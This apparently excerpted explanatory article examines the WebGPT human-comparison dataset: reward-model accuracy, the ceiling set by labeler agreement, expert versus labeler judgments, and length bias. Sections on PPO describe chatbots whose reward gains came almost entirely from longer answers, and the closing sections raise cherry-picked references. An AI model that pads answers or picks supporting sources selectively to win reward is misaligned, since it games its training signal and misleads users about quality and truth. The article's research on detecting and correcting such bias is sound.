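Longformer is a small model for long texts, with fewer than 200 million parameters. Xu and colleagues trained it with the same kind of loss as OpenAI's reward models. Curie, which they estimated at 6 billion parameters, took both answers as input together and predicted which was better. With 1,923 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the trained models' lead over the length heuristic could be partly luck.

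The same goes for Longformer's two-point gain from the references. On a separate set of 637 pairs, each with one human-written answer, adding the references lowered its accuracy from 62% to 60%. The model may be too small to determine whether an extract supports a claim.

Xu and colleagues count 17,598 comparisons, 1,980 fewer than OpenAI released. Their appendix describes all 17,598 as pairs of model-written answers and lists another 761 that compare a model's answer with a human's. They may have set aside the pairs with human answers, but even if all 761 came from the release, 1,219 comparisons would still be missing. The appendix doesn't explain the difference.

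Ties make up 4,533 of the 17,598 comparisons, or 26%. At that rate, they add about 0.18 to the lowest average loss a model can reach (26% of 0.69, the lowest possible loss on a tie).

### Why 73% is only a rough ceiling

Xu and colleagues use OpenAI's 73% agreement rate between labelers as the human score on this test. A reward model could in principle score higher by predicting which answer most labelers would choose. If 80% of labelers prefer answer A, a model that picks A will match a random labeler 80% of the time, but two random labelers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

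The true ceiling on accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If labelers split in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement rate of 73% means that 84% of them side with the majority, so a perfect model would score 84%. If they were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but a perfect model would score only 73%. Every other pattern gives a ceiling between 73% and 84%.

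OpenAI's 73% agreement rate is also a rough guide to the ceiling. It comes from only about 100 comparisons, and it includes ties, while Xu and colleagues tested only on pairs with a clear verdict, where people probably agree more often. Even so, 61% is well below any plausible ceiling, so the labels contain information that these models didn't learn.

### What the labelers valued

Xu and colleagues also asked whether experts judge answers differently from WebGPT's labelers. They hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and history, who made 260 judgments and explained each one. The researchers read 50 of these explanations and 50 written by the labelers. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and labelers 20 times. Experts treated completeness as decisive 12 times and labelers 6 times, while labelers put more weight on concision and specific detail.

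This doesn't show that labelers cared half as much about facts, because the two groups judged different questions, with answers from different models. The experts' form also asked them directly about factual errors and missing parts of the answer. Their explanations averaged 174 words, while the labelers' comments, which were optional, averaged 46. OpenAI had also told labelers to check whether sources supported a claim rather than whether it was true. As instructed, one labeler marked an answer down for a claim about chemical bonds "which its sources don't state".

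Experts disagreed with each other too. Two physicists compared explanations of how a loudspeaker can produce many frequencies at once. One rejected an answer's analogy with ocean waves because sound waves are a different type, and the other chose that answer because the analogy made it easy to understand. Because a single overall verdict hides this kind of disagreement, Xu and colleagues recommend collecting separate judgments of qualities such as factuality and completeness.

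Labelers often praised concision, but they chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. One labeler complained that an answer was "overly detailed", while another rejected one as "overly brief and simplistic". When labelers compared WebGPT with humans, they preferred the longer answer overall 52% of the time but rated the shorter one more coherent 62% of the time. Between two model-written answers, the longer one won 57% of the time. Experts chose the longer answer even more often, in 68% of 129 pairs. A preference for longer answers is therefore not just a sign of careless labeling, since a longer answer has more room to be complete.

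### How a slight tilt becomes a strong one

A reward model can turn this weak preference into a much stronger one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models from Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on about 18,000 WebGPT comparisons and tested them on 1,600. The longer answer won 55.7% of the pairs in their data. They then sampled eight new answers to each question and measured how closely the reward model's scores followed length, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none:

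| Training data | Accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Original plus random pairings | 62.5% | 0.35 |

A 55.7% preference for longer answers is compatible with a 0.72 correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length. A model that had learned only to add a little to the score for each extra word would pick the preferred answer 55.7% of the time, but its scores would correlate perfectly with length. Even a small length effect can dominate the scores if it is larger than the effect of everything else the model has learned.

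Singhal and colleagues trained the model for five passes through the data and tracked the gap between the scores it gave the two answers in each pair. Most gaps stayed close to zero, so the model was learning little from most comparisons. Its confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which the labeler had preferred the shorter one. A possible explanation is that training picks up length first because length is easy to measure and labelers prefer the longer answer slightly more often than not, whereas the reasons for their choices vary from pair to pair and are often hard to detect.

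The researchers removed that shortcut by discarding comparisons until, at every length difference, the longer and shorter answers won equally often. Accuracy then fell almost to chance. The loss of data probably doesn't explain this drop. If balancing removed little more than the surplus of wins for longer answers, it removed about 11% of the comparisons. At the rate OpenAI measured, losing that much data would lower accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

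Random pairing worked better. Singhal and colleagues paired losing answers with winning answers to other questions and labeled the losing answers as better because they were on topic. These pairs enlarged the dataset by 25%. Since winning answers tend to be slightly longer, choosing the longer answer would be wrong more often than right on the new pairs, so the model has to use how well the answer fits the question. Accuracy stayed about the same while the correlation with length halved, so a reward model can do this well on WebGPT while relying less on length.

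### What happened under PPO

The researchers next used PPO to train a chatbot, which answered without a browser, against the original reward model. The average length of its answers rose from 100 tokens to 230. Its average reward rose by 0.82, but only 2% of that gain was independent of length.

To get the 2%, they sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens each and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. Here is an invented example with two groups:

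| Length of answer | Before PPO | After PPO | Gain within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 80 answers, average reward −0.50 | 20 answers, average reward −0.48 | 0.02 |
| 220–239 tokens | 20 answers, average reward 0.30 | 80 answers, average reward 0.32 | 0.02 |
| All answers | −0.34 | 0.16 | |

The overall reward rises by 0.50, but answers of the same length improve by only 0.02, or 4% of the total. The rest comes from writing more long answers. In the real experiment, the average gain within length groups, weighted by the number of answers in each group, was 0.02 out of 0.82.

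That estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens. The reward then rose by only 0.20, and length still accounted for all but 15% of that gain.

Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of 156 tokens. The resulting chatbot beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on human judgments. With 500 test questions, a difference of two points is well within the margin of error.

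Simulated judges built from OpenAI's language models decided those win rates. Such judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers won only 48% of the time, even though they averaged 141 tokens and the length-only chatbot's averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the chatbot had to add more description to make its answers longer.

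One of their sample questions is which mixture a strong magnet can separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a long paragraph that included a muddled account of how the magnet works. PPO can improve answers, but rewards like these also strongly encourage longer ones.

### Newer models and judges

Length bias also affects newer reward models trained on other data. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two such models on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot responses, in which people chose the longer response 58% of the time. To try to correct the bias, they also trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trained the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with that prediction.

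| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer response | Accuracy when people chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 74% | 66% |
| Gemma2-9B | 81% | 48% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69% | 66% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than a point in both cases, so a reward model can have a serious length bias that doesn't show in its overall accuracy. The same check would be easy to run on WebGPT. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer more detail, so the ideal correlation with length may not be zero.

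Corrections for length bias can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions with short and padded versions of correct answers. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, gave padded answers higher scores, while some state-of-the-art reward models penalized them.

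Low accuracy is common on newer human judgments too. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the 70-billion-parameter Athene reward model matched people's choices 67% of the time and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 59%, so size alone evidently doesn't ensure high accuracy.

General-purpose chatbots used as judges do somewhat better. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million comparisons of long answers and tested three chatbots on a sample. GPT-4o matched people's choices 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each matched them 68% of the time. A simple statistical model that combined ratings of nine qualities, such as coherence and completeness, also reached 68%. The three chatbots are now old, so current ones may do better.

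When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171. Gemini's errors also favored longer answers, while Llama's were more balanced. Swapping the order of the answers lowered Gemini's and Llama's accuracy by about 2 points. These results aren't fully independent of WebGPT, because one of the three sources of LFQA-HP-1M is the collection that Xu and colleagues compiled. But that collection contributed only about 17,000 comparisons, and most of the rest come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. *LFQA-E*, a benchmark with 7,649 comparisons across 15 topics, likewise found that none of the 17 automatic metrics it tested was comparable to human judgment.

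### Support, truth and cherry-picked references

Higher accuracy on the WebGPT comparisons would still not make a reward model reliable at detecting whether answers are true, because the labelers judged only whether the quoted sources supported the claims. Suppose an answer about coffee and heart disease quotes one alarming study and ignores ten reassuring ones. Every claim in the answer may be supported, and nothing in the reward model's input shows that the other ten studies exist.

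Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. They suggested training models to find evidence for and against a claim, as in a debate, so that labelers would see both.

The WebGPT paper also reports a small test of how much the wording of a question matters. The test used a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. One affirming question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" WebGPT tended to give inaccurate answers more often when the question affirmed the false belief, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The models still refuted the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them. These were tests of the whole system, so they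 don't show how much of the problem came from the comparisons.

### Coverage, age and licence

A reward model can learn little from the comparisons about how people judge answers in other languages, or other kinds of writing such as code or fiction, because nearly all the questions come from one English-language forum. The comparisons may also reflect a particular cultural viewpoint. When Nakano and colleagues asked a WebGPT model 64 times what a wedding looks like, 20 answers mentioned America and only 4 focused on another named culture. The answer with the highest reward acknowledged that weddings vary, but only by noting that there is no typical *American* wedding. The researchers listed the model's original training data, web searches, the contractors and their own team as possible influences.

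The answers are also old. Except for those written by humans, they come from GPT-3 models from 2021, so a reward model trained on them learns to tell those models' strengths from their mistakes. A newer model may make subtler mistakes that rarely appear in the data. OpenAI suspected that, with PPO, the reward model was scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. This problem is likely to be greater for models several generations later.

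The WebGPT paper gives a download address for the dataset but states no licence. Xu and colleagues released their own expert judgments under the MIT licence, but that doesn't determine the terms for OpenAI's data. The records also contain text by Reddit users and extracts from other people's websites, so even a licence from OpenAI might not cover everything.
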